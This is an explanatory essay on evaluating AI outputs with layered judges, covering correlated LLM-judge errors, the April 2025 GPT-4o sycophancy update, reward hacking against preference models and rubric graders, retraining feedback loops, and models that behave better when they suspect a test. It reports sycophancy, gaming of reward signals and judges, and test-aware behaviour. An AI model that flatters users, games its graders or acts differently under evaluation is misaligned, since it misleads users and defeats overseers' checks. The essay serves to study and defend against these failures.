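In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs, but they were both wrong 7.7 times as often. When one judge was wrong, a given second judge was also wrong about 60% of the time. The average correlation (ρ) between two judges' errors was 0.56.

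For n judges, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is 1.4 for these three. A panel of ten weaker judges had a correlation of only 0.21 and was worth 3.5. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Mixing strong and weak judges did make the errors more varied, but on these 400 pairs the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

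Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the layers miss the same fault. If three layers each miss 20% of faults and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.44, all three layers could miss anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1% of faults. A team that wants this number has to count joint misses directly.

Shared errors help to explain why the cascades that Rao and Callison-Burch simulated gained so little accuracy. They compared the most confident errors of Jev, the cheap rater, with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been unrelated. Some of these may not be real errors, because human raters disagreed about most of the items that had more than one human rater.

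Judges also share errors with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors. A judge that makes the same error as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves.

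*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that all nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one example with models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

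The evidence on judges that grade their own answers is less consistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge favoured its own answers. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-5.6-sol overrated itself by about twice the gap between the top two models. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the effect across many studies as small, uneven and mostly a matter of style, and cites one in which eight of 20 judges favoured themselves and nine did the opposite. A team can avoid this bias by not letting a model grade itself, but that doesn't remove the errors that different models share. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) shared about two thirds of their errors, and both accepted 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

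People's errors overlap less with a model's than another model's do, but they are not independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. These rates are high partly because the team chose tasks that models find difficult.

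People who had help from a model were less useful as a separate layer. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet. Accuracy was similarly lower with a second kind of assistance, which used Gemini. The study wasn't designed to prove that the help caused the drop, but the result fits the earlier findings on radiologists.

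The overlap in errors varies by task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and models could spot fake legal evidence. Four models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. The correlations between people and models were only 0.26 to 0.34.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty model that got past several layers, including human ones. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

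The update combined several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model even more agreeable.

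OpenAI then ran its usual reviews. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well on those ratings.

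Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy. The update had good numbers, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' impressions. It later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

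A few experts noticed before launch that the model's personality seemed odd, but nobody had agreed beforehand how much weight to give such concerns. An odd personality could not block a launch the way a failed safety evaluation could, and the experts' impressions were easy to overrule when test results were favourable.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

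In the statistics blog post *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica doubts that experts' impressions are a stable measure, because people's sense of what is appropriate varies from person to person and changes as they get used to these models. That is a good reason not to treat one tester's discomfort as proof, but it doesn't justify ignoring that discomfort.

### Selecting for a high score

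The thumbs-up signal is an example of a wider problem. A preference model may predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and still fail when a system searches for the answers the model scores highest, because the search also finds answers that the model scores too highly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example that fits the shop. The assistant writes three kinds of reply:

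| Reply | How often the assistant writes it | Customers who find it acceptable | Preference model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Vague | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Gushing | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

The preference model is right about the two common kinds and overrates the rare one. If the assistant now writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score, the results are:

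| Drafts per reply | Average score | Acceptable to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 76% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 256 | 0.64 | 40% |

At first, choosing by score helps because it replaces vague replies with clear ones. With more drafts, at least one is usually gushing, and that one gets the highest score. The score never falls, so the shop couldn't tell from the score alone that the replies were getting worse.

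Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found this pattern in a 2022 simulation. They trained a preference model to imitate a fixed "gold" preference model, which stood in for people, then optimised a language model against the imitation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models (a measure of how much their output probabilities differ), then declined. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that no people judged the outputs, so applying the result to deployed systems requires a further inference.

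Selecting for a high score doesn't always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a preference model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so the answers it scores highest are the best ones.

Newer studies find the same divergence when an LLM judge supplies the reward. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o mini graded a small model's medical answers against a list of criteria during training. Its scores kept rising, while those from three frontier judges levelled off. Early in training, all three frontier judges rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger training judge, this share stayed between 15% and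 21%. Even with the stronger judge, though, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges not given them preferred the original.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger fall. Training raised a small model's score on medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral to a doctor. The reward was a weighted sum, so the model could offset missing the key decision by adding easy advice. Requiring groups of the same criteria to be met together recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so this is indirect evidence of how doctors would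 judge the answers.

Testing a model with a different judge from the one used in training may not expose its faults. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that exploit judges, and that the same tricks earned high scores on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with a different judge.

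A preference model can accurately predict users' reactions even when those reactions are a poor measure of whether the chatbot helped. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot answers would get a heart emoji. Its average scores for ten chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users gave hearts. When the team gave this prediction a large weight in training, hearts rose by 28% in a live test at Meta, but the score from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16%. Because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, the chatbot also began saying goodbye when there was no reason to, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

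### Retraining only on escalated cases

A preference model needs new labels as the assistant changes. The cheapest source is the doubtful cases that people have already reviewed, but training the model only on those can make it worse over time.

Suppose the assistant starts inventing refund deadlines in warm, well-written replies, and the preference model is 95% sure that these replies are good. Reviewers read only the cases the model doubts, so none of these replies reaches them or appears in the new training data, however many times the shop retrains. If the shop also rewards the assistant for high scores, the assistant will write more of these replies, and reviewers would see no increase in errors.

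The model may also get worse at judging ordinary answers. If half of the escalated answers are bad, a model trained only on them doesn't learn that most answers are good, and it may become too strict. Choosing cases by the model's own confidence need not bias it if it can represent people's preferences exactly, because people's verdicts on any particular answer stay the same. But a real model fits best where it has labels and has to extrapolate elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes optimisation as pushing a system towards the areas where the preference data provide little information.

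The danger grows if the shop trains the model on its own high-confidence verdicts as though they were human labels, because each round of training then reinforces mistakes from the previous one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar loop, but in training the assistant rather than in retraining on escalated cases. A reward for a "Nerdy" personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The mentions spread to answers without that personality, and some of those answers became training data for later models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the cause only after users and staff had noticed the mentions.

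The shop can reduce drift by adding its audit labels to the training data after using them to measure the current model. If people read all 900 flagged answers and 300 of the other 8,500, each audit label should count about 28 times as much as a label on a flagged answer, so that the training data match the real traffic.

Regularly retraining the preference model on new outputs helps only partly. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the gap between the preference model's score and true quality shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never disappeared.

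### When a model suspects a test

Adding raters doesn't help if the outputs they grade are unrepresentative. In a test before launch, the automatic checks, the judge model and the human reviewers usually all grade the same outputs. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, those outputs will correctly pass every layer, but the model will behave worse once customers use it.

Good test results are weaker evidence when a model has identified the conversation as a likely test, because it may behave differently with customers. Grading a sample of live conversations avoids much of this problem because it evaluates the answers customers received.

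### What helps

A different kind of rater is more useful than another of the same kind, but someone still has to decide which to believe when they disagree. In Shi and colleagues' study, always picking the right rater would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better rater alone. For serious faults, it may be safer to investigate whenever either rater objects and accept the extra false alarms.

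A team has to test its layers on the same cases to find out whether they fail together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes this for doctors and AI models, and notes that lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. The shop could plant 100 bad answers and count how many get past all three layers. If each layer missed 20% of them independently, about one would get through. If ten get through, the layers tend to miss the same faults. Planted faults cover only the kinds someone has thought of, so customer complaints are a useful second source.

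Audits of fresh random samples find errors that the automatic layers made with high confidence and so never escalated to people, provided that reviewers can recognise them. Audits work less well for a fault like sycophancy, because each answer may look acceptable on its own and the reviewers' form may have no question about sycophancy.

Open-ended reading, in which the reader has no checklist and looks for anything strange, is better suited to such faults. Meta's team found the needless goodbyes partly by reading conversations, and the goblin investigation included those words because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for a check. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives some further support. When people and AI systems reviewed scientific papers, the AI systems wrote most of the comments on experiments and formal mathematics, while people concentrated on broader, more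 abstract concerns.

People reading a new model's answers need the original model's answers for comparison. In 100 answers from Meta's most heavily optimised chatbot, about three would contain "bye", compared with about one from the original, and nobody would notice that from the new answers alone. A change in tone is much easier to see when people read both versions' replies to the same questions. Many of the odd goodbyes came in a row within one conversation, so reading whole conversations is better than reading single answers.

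Finally, someone has to be able to act on what readers report. The shop can decide in advance how serious a warning must be to delay an update. If a week's delay costs $2,000 and a bad launch costs $40,000, a delay that would reveal the fault is worthwhile whenever the warning means more than a 5% chance of a bad launch. The testers need only make that chance plausible, not prove that the model is faulty. The shop can use the week to develop a test for what worries them, such as comparing how the old and new versions respond to customers who are clearly mistaken.

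Giving testers the right to block releases can hold up good updates, since some warnings will be false and testers may object to any change they aren't used to. The shop can record each warning before anyone sees the A/B results, then note whether a fault turned up. After a few dozen updates, it would have a rough idea of how often its testers are right.
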